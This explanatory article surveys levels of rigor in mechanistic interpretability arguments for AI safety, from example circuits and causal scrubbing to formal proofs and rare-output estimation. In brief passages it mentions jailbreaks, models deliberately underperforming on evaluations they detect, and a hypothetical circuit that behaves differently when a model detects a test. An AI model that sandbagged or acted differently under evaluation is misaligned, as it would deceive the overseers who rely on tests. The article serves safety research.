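# Levels of rigor in mechanistic arguments for AI safety: from example circuits to formal proofs

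## What a mechanistic safety argument claims

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that no programmer chose. A training process adjusts the weights until the network performs well on examples, and then they stay fixed. To run the network on an input, a computer multiplies and adds numbers through successive layers to produce an output. The intermediate values, called activations, change with the input. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a score for each token that could come next.

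Mechanistic interpretability studies what algorithm a network's weights carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. A mechanistic safety argument depends on the predictive part of this definition, because it uses facts about a model's internal computation to support a claim about how the model will behave on untested inputs. These arguments range in rigor from a circuit backed by a few checks to formal proofs about the weights. A circuit is a part of the network, with an account of what it computes, that supposedly produces a given behavior.

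*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network small enough to serve as a running example, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind current language models, in which a step called attention sets how much each input number contributes to the output. The researchers worked out from the weights that attention favors larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and that the network then copies the number it attends to into the output. If that account is right and omits nothing important, it explains correct answers on inputs that nobody has run.

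### The form of the claim

Gross and colleagues set out to prove statements of this form:

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b, for pairs (l, t) from D

Here M is the model, t is an input, and l is the right answer to it. D is the input distribution, which is the set of inputs the claim covers and how often each occurs. The function f scores the model's output against the right answer, E takes the average over D, and b is the number the average must reach. In the four-number task, every input is equally likely and f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the claim is that accuracy is at least b.

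Safety claims are more often upper bounds on something bad than lower bounds on an average score. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study the probability that an input from D leads to an output with property C, where C is a formal test that returns 1 or 0. The safety claim is then that this probability is at most p. For yes-or-no properties, the two kinds of bound are equivalent. If an output scores 0 when it has the bad property and 1 otherwise, a bad-output rate of at most p is the same as an average score of at least 1 − p.

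Someone has to specify the distribution D, the test and the number p before a mechanistic safety argument can begin, and this is hard for a deployed model. D would have to be whatever users type over the coming months. The test would have to distinguish, say, usable instructions for a weapon from useless ones, whereas Wu and Hilton's experiments use a much simpler property, whether one particular token gets the highest score. How low p should be depends on the use and the possible harm, not on the network's internals, so it belongs in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

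### What testing alone supports

When a network has few possible inputs, testing it on all of them gives its exact accuracy. Anyone can do this for the four-number network, which has 16,777,216 inputs. Language models have far too many. Even the small ones in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 7 × 10^46 inputs of just ten tokens, so testers have to take a sample.

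Suppose n independent tests show no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is called the 95% upper limit. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, which they credit to Hanley, for n above 30. They were writing for fellow surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths or complications.

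Ten thousand clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show it. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and deployed use at billions of queries a day. Wu and Hilton point out that when a behavior is much rarer than 1/n, its observed frequency in n samples is almost always zero, so the samples cannot distinguish a rate of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. To get true values for tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each distribution, which is feasible for transformers of one to four layers but hardly for models a company would deploy.

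Tests are still useful, because the problem is limited to rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, shows with easily checked arithmetic that 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to rule out a 1% harm rate at the 95% confidence level. But 520 such prompts, the size of one public benchmark, do little to distinguish a harm rate of one in a thousand from half that rate. A result with no harmful responses is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all.

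Better statistics can extract more information from the same tests. Language models sample their outputs at random, so a query that has produced a harmless answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues measured this chance for each query, fitted a curve to the ten highest values and extrapolated. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next use produces a kind of failure the testers have not yet seen. This bound stays valid however often a developer checks it before deciding to stop testing.

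The conclusions a clean record supports can also depend on how the system will be used. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task and has failed ten out of ten test runs at each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, this record supports 97.5% confidence that the chance of completion is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

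These results all hold only if deployment resembles testing. Li and colleagues assume independent samples from a fixed deployment distribution, with an extension for shifts the developer knows about. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need success rates in deployment to be no higher than in the audit, and they state that the audit does not test this. The assumption can fail when users change their habits. It can also fail because of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, which Wu and Hilton note can make formerly rare inputs common. Even a tenfold increase in n helps little if models deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, which Kaur notes they can do.

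### Why the mechanism might support more

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe two mechanisms that could lead a model to refuse the same request. The model might represent the request as toxic, or it might react to the mention of a particular demographic group that tended to appear alongside toxicity in the training data. On a test set where toxicity and mentions of the group coincide, both mechanisms produce the same error-free results. Mueller and colleagues judge the first much more likely to generalize safely, which seems right. No number of further tests of the same kind would tell the two mechanisms apart, but examining the model's internals might.

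Knowing a mechanism can also make each test cover more inputs. In the four-number network, Gross and colleagues found that attention depends on the values of the numbers and hardly at all on their positions. To the extent that this holds for the rest of the network too, the network gives the same answer for all 24 orders of four different numbers, so testing one order covers them all. Researchers who make mechanistic arguments hope for similar savings on a far larger scale.

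The phrase "hardly at all" is the weak point, because the weights that carry position are small but not zero. They belong to the remainder, the part of the network's computation that an explanation leaves unexplained. Researchers usually check a remainder by ablation, which means replacing an internal value of the network and seeing whether the behavior depends on it. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs or, as Mueller and colleagues also describe, the value the network computed on some other input. The drop in performance measures how much the replaced part mattered. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of attention to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

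That is good evidence that the part is dispensable on average, but weaker evidence about any single input, since the average can stay the same while some answers turn wrong and others turn right. This hardly matters for a network that can be run on every input. Large networks can't be tested this way, and what the remainder does on the untested inputs is the open question in every mechanistic safety argument.

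### Four ways to treat the remainder

In a hypothetical example, the explained part of a network puts the right answer 5 points ahead of its nearest rival on some input. The rest of the network usually changes this lead by about 1 point in either direction, but what is known about the weights doesn't rule out a change as bad as −8.

Someone who argues from an example circuit points out that the lead is 5 and the answer is right, and perhaps that a few ablations suggest the rest of the network does not matter much. They do not consider how the rest of the network behaves on other inputs.

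A second researcher resamples the remainder, replacing its contribution with the values it had on a thousand other inputs. The lead ranges from about 2 to 8, so the answer is right every time. Causal scrubbing, a procedure for testing explanations by intervention, works similarly. Resampling is much harder to pass by luck, but it still tests only a sample. By the 3/n rule, a thousand draws without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%.

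The third way is to estimate the remainder's effect under stated assumptions. If its contribution follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that it wipes out a lead of 5 is about 3 in 10 million, which is too small to measure with a thousand samples. Wu and Hilton applied a similar idea to real models. One of their methods splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent, so that n runs of the model yield n² combinations, or some 4.3 billion from about 65,000 runs. The estimate depends on the independence assumption, which can be wrong. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent and that language model activations contain extreme values more often than a bell curve allows. In their experiments, the method tended to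 overestimate the probabilities of rare outputs. For a safety estimate, that is better than underestimating them, but the error could go the other way in other cases.

Finally, one can assume the worst case. If the remainder contributes −8, the lead becomes −3, the answer is wrong, and the input cannot count toward the bound. A proof must assume the worst case wherever the explanation is incomplete, because a theorem must hold for every value the remainder might take. The resulting bound needs no assumption about how the remainder typically behaves, but it may be vacuous. For example, a proof may guarantee only that accuracy is at least 0% for a network that is nearly always right.

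The ordering of the four levels was devised for this reference, and the field has no agreed scale of this kind. It draws on the work of Gross and colleagues, who describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which sets the unexplained parts to whatever values hurt performance most, and compare it with the ordinary ablations of interpretability research. They also suggest relaxing the worst case to "typical-case heuristic guarantees", which is roughly the step from the fourth level down to the third. A claim at a higher level depends less on luck and unproved assumptions, but it isn't always more useful. In the invented case, the estimate of 3 in 10 million is informative if the bell curve is right, while the proof gives no information.

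### Average-case and worst-case claims

A safety argument can make an average-case claim, about how often something happens over a distribution of inputs, or a worst-case claim, that it never happens on any input in some set. Gross and colleagues make average-case claims, even though their proofs assume the worst about the unexplained part of the network. These choices are separate, because one can make that assumption and still conclude only that the network is right on, say, 95% of inputs.

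A network with high average accuracy can still give many wrong answers. The four-number network is 99.92% accurate over 16,777,216 equally likely inputs, so it gets about 13,400 of them wrong. A user who types numbers at random will rarely see an error, but one who wants an error needs to find only one of these inputs and can then enter it repeatedly.

Claims also differ in how many inputs they cover. The narrowest explain or guarantee the output on a single input. Much work on formal verification of neural networks concerns local robustness, the property that small changes to a given input don't change the output. A model can be proven robust around each of a thousand test images and still fail on the next one. Gross and colleagues contrast local robustness with their own target, performance over the whole input distribution. The broadest claims cover every possible input, so they hold regardless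 of how often each input occurs.

Because language models sample their outputs at random, even a single input can have a failure rate. Jones and colleagues therefore separate the worst-query risk, the highest chance of a bad output among n queries, from the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of the n queries produces a bad output. If query i produces a bad output with probability pᵢ, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output, the worst-query risk is one in a million and the aggregate risk is about 63%.

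A very low average-case rate gives some protection when the distribution changes. If D yields bad outputs at a rate of at most p, and no input is more than k times as likely in actual use as it was under D, then the rate in use is at most k × p. With p at one in a billion, inputs can become up to a thousand times as likely and the rate still stays at or below one in a million. This is a good reason to want estimates of rates too low to measure by sampling, and it is relevant to Wu and Hilton's work on such small probabilities, which was motivated by worst-case performance when inputs shift. The bound does not protect against an adversary who finds one bad input and submits only that. In that case k is one divided by the input's probability under D, which is too large for the bound to be useful, so protection would require a claim about all inputs.

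## The case for example circuits as evidence

The least rigorous mechanistic arguments describe a circuit and report only a few checks. Their defenders hold that a young science has to begin this way. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) compares the study of circuits to early microscopy. In the 1660s, Robert Hooke published microscope drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The drawings were purely qualitative, but they changed biology by showing biologists that there was something to study at that scale.

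One good example is enough to show that something exists. In 2020 many researchers doubted that single neurons had any describable function, and one thoroughly examined circuit can refute the strongest form of that doubt, the view that no neuron has one. It can't show how common such circuits are or what else a network contains.

### Curve detectors and dog heads

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Their best-supported example is a family of neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own preferred angle. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, four of which concern what activates them. Images optimized to activate one of these neurons contained curves, as did the photographs that activated it most. Artificial curves activated the neurons as expected. Rotating a photograph gradually silenced one neuron and activated the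 next in the family.

The other three arguments use the weights. Each curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and these weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the neuron adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at every point. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights. In the next layer, the neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and similar shapes. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. This is probably the best evidence of the seven, because a wrong account would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

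Even so, Olah and colleagues report many smaller weights whose role they do not understand, and they concede that the neurons might occasionally fire for some other kind of image. They conclude only that such images are rare or have weaker effects. That is enough to establish what the neurons mostly do, but a safety argument about rare inputs would have to account for the exceptions.

A second circuit, which detects dog heads, spans four layers. The network has one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The two inhibit each other, and a later layer combines them into neurons that respond to either. A cruder mechanism that detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement could also have recognized dogs, and accuracy figures would not have shown which mechanism training had produced. The evidence is weaker than for curves, however, because the researchers had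 not yet tested their account by editing the weights.

A reader could object that the researchers chose these examples because they came out well. The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues call such neurons a major challenge for their program. If one neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds into another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Selection doesn't weaken the claim that readable circuits exist, but it does weaken Olah and colleagues' further claim that most neurons, or other directions in activation space, are understandable. That claim is about a proportion, and they base it on thousands of hours of experience rather than a random sample. They are more cautious about whether the same circuits form in other networks. They found curve detectors in four vision architectures but describe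 their evidence as "anecdotal".

### A circuit that picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to a language model, GPT-2 small, and measured how well their explanation held up. The model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John the subject, so the researchers named the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. A simple procedure solves all of them: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

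They measure performance by the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one on a typical prompt. The right name scored higher on 99.3% of the prompts.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head is a unit that moves information from some positions in the text to others. To find the heads that matter, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output with a method they call path patching:

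1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on an altered prompt with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with every head fixed at its original value except one, the sender, which gets its value from the altered prompt.
3. Record how this changes the input to a chosen receiver, which may be a later head or the final output.
4. Run the IOI prompt once more, change only the receiver's input to the recorded value and measure the logit difference.

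A large drop means that the direct path from sender to receiver carries information the model needs for the task. The method is a resampling ablation applied to one path at a time, replacing the value sent along that path with the value the network computed on another input.

Using path patching to the output, Wang and colleagues found three heads that raise the score of the right name. They call these heads name movers because they attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. To test the copying, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Earlier in the circuit, they found four S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which reduce the name movers' attention to John. These depend on heads active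 at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition. Induction heads, already known for continuing repeated sequences, produce the same signal with help from previous token heads.

Two more groups did not fit the simple procedure. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The researchers discovered backup name movers when they disabled all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had compensated. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, or 18% of the heads in the model. The researchers report 1.1% because they count each head separately at every position in the text.

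An especially informative test supported Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that the S-inhibition heads transmit both where the repeated name first occurred and which name it is. They replaced the heads' output with values from prompts in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. Reversing both changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model ranked "John" above "Mary" by almost as much as it had ranked "Mary" above "John". Adding a position effect of 2.31 and a name effect of 0.99, with the sign of each reversed when its signal was reversed, matched the results across six combinations with an average error of 7%. The researchers fitted these two numbers to the same six results, so the sum summarizes those results well but was not tested as a prediction.

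### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit C by three criteria. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) the average when they replace every head outside C with its mean activation over prompts with three unrelated names.

Faithfulness elsewhere means the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes, but here it requires only a small difference in average performance between the model and the circuit, |F(M) − F(C)|. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Because F is an average, this figure can hide errors that cancel out. The researchers also left the MLPs, the layers between the attention layers that process each position separately, running. The model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, and their role remained unexplained. The strongest reason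 to doubt this measure is that a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored better, with a gap of only 0.1.

The completeness test is meant to catch missing parts. If a network has two independent mechanisms for a task and either is sufficient, a circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore removed a set of heads K from both the circuit C and the model M and compared what was left. For a complete circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the researchers tested random subsets and whole groups of heads. These gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But when they built K one head at a time to maximize the difference, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The match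 with the other 87% figure is a coincidence, and here a high value counts against the circuit. On this test the full circuit did about as badly as the simpler one.

Minimality requires each head in the circuit to have an effect once some suitable set of other heads is removed. Every head met this criterion, though some effects were as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

The paper's abstract fairly acknowledges "remaining gaps in our understanding". The position and name experiments leave little doubt that GPT-2 small contains a mechanism of roughly this kind, but the search for bad subsets suggests that the 26 heads are not all of it.

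### What the circuit supports about new inputs

Wang and colleagues used their account to look for inputs on which the model would fail. If the model depends on detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. They inserted a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they instead inserted a sentence that repeated the wrong name, as a control, the error rate was 0.4%.

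Example circuits are best at supplying hypotheses about where a model is fragile, and this hypothesis was right. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit. The description of the 26 heads doesn't imply a failure rate of 23.4% rather than 5% or 60%, so the researchers had to run the model to measure it. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, which never happens in the original prompts and which their account doesn't cover.

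Even on ordinary prompts, GPT-2 small's success rate on IOI depends on what counts as success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses IOI to study the prompts the model gets wrong, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, but they count only whether the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, and some third word may have a higher probability than both. That may explain the discrepancy, though the prompts may also differ.

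The account also doesn't carry over unchanged to a larger model of the same family. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads with a large direct effect on the output, but some of them attended to neither name. They defend their narrow focus by comparing it to the study of model organisms in biology, where studying one species closely often leads to discoveries about others, though those discoveries still have to be confirmed in the other species.

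Example circuits are better at showing that a danger exists than that it doesn't. If researchers found one well-confirmed circuit that made a model behave differently when it detected a test, that would be a serious concern even if such circuits were rare. Finding a hundred harmless circuits in the same model would provide little evidence about the parts nobody had examined.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

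The accounts so far have been broadly right, if incomplete, but an account can also look right and be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer. To interpret a neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

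Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. This suggests that the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences, but they were not evidence that a neuron had a special role, because random directions yielded patterns just as often.

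Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same small cluster. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a different dataset yields a different cluster. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others. Still, some patterns were real. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and words that the researchers checked, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation increased in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance.

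This weakens one of the seven arguments for curve detectors, the one based on photographs from a single dataset, but does little to weaken the one based on the hand-built copy. It weakens the case for the IOI circuit more, because most of that evidence comes from 15 templates, although Wang and colleagues also checked several of the heads on sequences of random tokens.

### Controls with untrained networks

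A stricter check is to apply the same method to an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. A simple classifier could use the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. An untrained network still produces different activations for different words, so a classifier can learn to use them even though the network computes nothing about sentiment.

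The paper collects similar results for more elaborate methods. It cites work from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into supposedly meaningful features, found interpretable-looking features in random transformers, and in which searches for circuits and higher-level algorithms also returned explanations of random networks. It proposes comparing each finding with what the same method finds in randomized copies of the network. With 20 copies, a trained network that scores higher than all of them gives a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold. Other controls randomize only one block of layers or use a partly trained version of the network. The paper credits Shi and colleagues (2024) with the closest existing version of such a test for circuits.

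The two historical cases would probably hold up against a random-network control. An untrained GPT-2 should have no consistent preference for the right name, so there would be no behavior for a circuit to explain. The comparison of name movers with average heads is also already a modest control. The hand-built curve detector would be hard to match with random weights. A random-network control is most damaging to findings that consist only of a pattern someone noticed or a classifier that worked.

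The deeper problem, according to *The Dead Salmons*, is that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. The backup name movers are a small example. When more than one mechanism is sufficient for a behavior, ablations can support different explanations depending on what the researcher removes first. The paper reports that many circuits can be both faithful and minimal yet incompatible with one another, and that they may make different predictions about unseen data. A random-network control can't distinguish between them, since all of them may beat it. The paper recommends that researchers report all surviving explanations, but it exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Defenders of example circuits could accept this exemption, provided nobody later cites an exploratory result as a test.

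### Choosing between explanations

If several explanations fit the data, researchers need a reason to prefer one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list such reasons from the philosophy of science, prompted in part by two groups' incompatible explanations of one small network. They distinguish accuracy, the probability an explanation assigns to data its author already had, from fruitfulness, the probability it assigns to data collected later. Only fruitfulness is direct evidence about untested inputs. By this standard, results on the prompts with two repeated names are stronger evidence than a slightly higher faithfulness score on the original templates.

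They also want explanations to be hard to vary. In their formal version, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase the logarithm of its accuracy by more than it increases its complexity. The backup name movers look weak by this standard, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads with an arbitrary cutoff and say that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behavior. A plausible story with many interchangeable parts can be made to fit almost any result, and a fluent one can be wrong in its details. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an account of the IOI circuit by the language model GPT-5 in which the S-inhibition heads lower the subject's score directly, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they work by reducing the name movers' attention to the subject. The account also credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood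 Research and the University of California, Berkeley, and lists a head that Wang and colleagues had classed as "fuzzy" as a standard induction head.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit circuits with giving causal accounts that experiments can refute. Their main complaint is that researchers rarely explain several behaviors with the same parts, and that there is no general law for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Induction heads are a partial exception, since they contribute to many tasks. But in the IOI circuit, their output marks the position of a repeated name. Wang and colleagues had not expected this use from the earlier work, so they had to study even this familiar part again.

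## The case for testing explanations by intervention

Researchers who find a circuit usually also choose how to test it, and they can easily choose tests it will pass. Mueller and colleagues complain that most interpretability studies use ad hoc evaluations, which makes their results hard to compare. Proponents of intervention tests want a fixed procedure in which researchers first state which parts of the network matter and what information each part carries, then derive experiments from that statement. If the network performs much worse in those experiments, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

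*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a procedure for testing explanations by intervention. The researchers wanted something like property-based testing in software, where a computer automatically checks a program against its author's claims. Without such a test, a reader has to understand both the explanation and the behavior in depth and then rely on personal judgment.

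### Causal scrubbing step by step

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of two graphs and a mapping between them. The first graph represents the network's computation, with operations as nodes and edges showing where each operation's output goes. The second, smaller graph represents the algorithm that the network supposedly carries out. The mapping assigns each node in the second graph to a node in the first.

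Redwood Research illustrate the method with a network that takes three numbers and has internal parts A, B, C and D. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. C and the third number supposedly don't matter. One run of the procedure, with some inputs invented here, goes backward from the output:

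1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and note its right answer, which is yes.
2. If the hypothesis is right, only D's yes or no affects the output. Draw another input with the same yes or no, such as (8, 0, 4), to stand in for the reference input at D.
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, draw one that agrees on the second number, such as (1, 2, 6).
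4. For C, draw any input at all, such as (0, 7, 5).
5. Compute A, B and C on their separate inputs, feed the three activations into D, and score the output against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

The same rule applies to earlier steps in the model, so because A supposedly uses only the first number, the other two numbers that reach A can come from another random input. The researchers repeat this many times and average the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. The average should hardly change if the hypothesis is right, but if C does affect the answer, the random values from C will cause errors.

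A high score on this test is impressive only if the hypothesis is specific. The hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits no swaps, so the network runs normally and gets a perfect score. Each further claim about what a part doesn't depend on permits more swaps, and each swap could damage performance.

Causal scrubbing uses resampling ablations throughout, and the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* explains why with a small example. Suppose a network normally uses modules M1 and M2, but has also learned to use M3 as a backup when M2 is switched off. Setting M2 to zero activates M3, so performance barely falls and M2 looks unimportant. Resampling instead gives M2 a normal-looking value from a different input, so M3 stays inactive and performance drops. Real language models have such backups, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, and *The Hydra Effect* reports the same behavior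 for whole layers of attention heads.

### The share of loss recovered

The usual score compares three losses:

share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact network, and L_scrubbed is the loss after all the swaps. L_random is a baseline, usually the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers across outputs. If the random baseline is 0.7, the model loss 0.1 and the scrubbed loss 0.2, the share is (0.7 − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.1), or 83%. The swaps raised the loss by 0.1, out of a gap of 0.6 between the intact network and the baseline.

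According to the appendix, the score should not be read as the fraction of the network explained. It can be negative, and it can exceed 100% if the scrubbed network does better than the original. It also depends heavily on the baseline, as the first of Redwood Research's two case studies shows.

### Balancing brackets

The researchers trained a three-layer transformer to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and the nesting depth never becomes negative when the string is read from one end. The network was right on 99.99% of random strings, with a loss of 0.0003. The researchers had already studied it informally and believed that two attention heads checked the count and a third checked the depth.

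Their simplest version of this hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. It was wrong in one respect, because the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Adding this raised the score to 93%. The researchers point out that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing. Strings with equal counts often start with an opening parenthesis, and a claim about one property can score well when the network uses a correlated one.

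Redwood Research then made the hypothesis more specific. Adding only an account of where the two counting heads get their information lowered the score from 93% to 88%. Adding only an account of the depth check lowered it to 84%, and adding both lowered it to 72%. The full hypothesis requires the procedure to combine activations from up to 51 different strings in one run, so small inaccuracies accumulate.

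The depth check was especially fragile. The first account of it recovered 77%, because the third head labels a string unbalanced if it detects a problem at any position, and the procedure draws a separate string for each position. A single string with a slight trace of imbalance can therefore flip the answer. The researchers traced part of the difficulty to an earlier head, which they had assumed attends only to later parentheses. It also attends somewhat to earlier ones, and correcting the account raised the score to 84%.

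One of the researchers pointed out in a comment that the final 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than that of a model that ignores its input. Since 26% of the strings are balanced, a model that always gives a 26% probability of "balanced" has a loss of about 0.57. Using that as the baseline, instead of the loss on shuffled answers, would give a score of about −113%. The researcher acknowledged that the team should probably have reported this comparison, but argued that the hypothesis was still meaningful. The scrubbed network remains very confident when it is wrong, which greatly increases the loss, and the researcher expected that rescaling its confidence would make it much better than a constant guess. That is plausible, but the 72% is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers calculated it.

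### Induction heads

The second case study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested an explanation that many researchers already accepted, using a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "ley" after "Durs" when "Dursley" occurred earlier. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to a token whose marker matches the current token, and copies that token.

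An attention head uses its input in three ways. The query determines what the current position looks for, the keys determine which earlier positions match, and the values determine what the head copies. Testing the standard account of each separately recovered 90% of the loss for the values, 79% for the keys and only 51% for the query. Testing all three together recovered 35%. The researchers then revised the account:

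| Account of the induction heads' input | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run without any swaps | 91% |
| Three of those heads only attend to copies of the current token, and the fourth follows its average pattern again | 86% |
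| The fourth head follows a different pattern near certain words and punctuation marks | 89% |

The researchers deliberately accepted a drop from 91% to 86% to get a more specific account. Leaving four heads untouched had raised the score but explained nothing about those heads. Even the last version is not a complete explanation in human terms. It includes a rule, which the researchers call "clearly somewhat wrong", that the fourth head behaves unusually after "a", "an" and several quotation marks.

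These percentages are not comparable with those for the bracket network. Here 0% corresponds to a loss of 0.213, measured when the induction heads received a different text, and 100% to the intact model's loss of 0.160, so the whole scale covers a difference of 0.053. The standard account's score of 35% was also less surprising than it might seem. Some of the people who had proposed the account guessed the result roughly right when the researchers described the experiment and asked them to predict it. They already knew that the account was a simplification, and the test measured how much it left out.

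A few months after publication, one of Redwood's own researchers wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and thought explanations at this level might be good enough for safety work or useless for it. The same researcher wanted to judge explanations by practical tasks, such as finding inputs that make the model fail, and to use the scores only to search for promising explanations. In a later retrospective, one of the researchers wrote that the negative results led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later, and doubted that anyone has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. The two case studies alone don't support a view that bleak, but the test did reveal gaps in explanations that had looked good, as its designers wanted.

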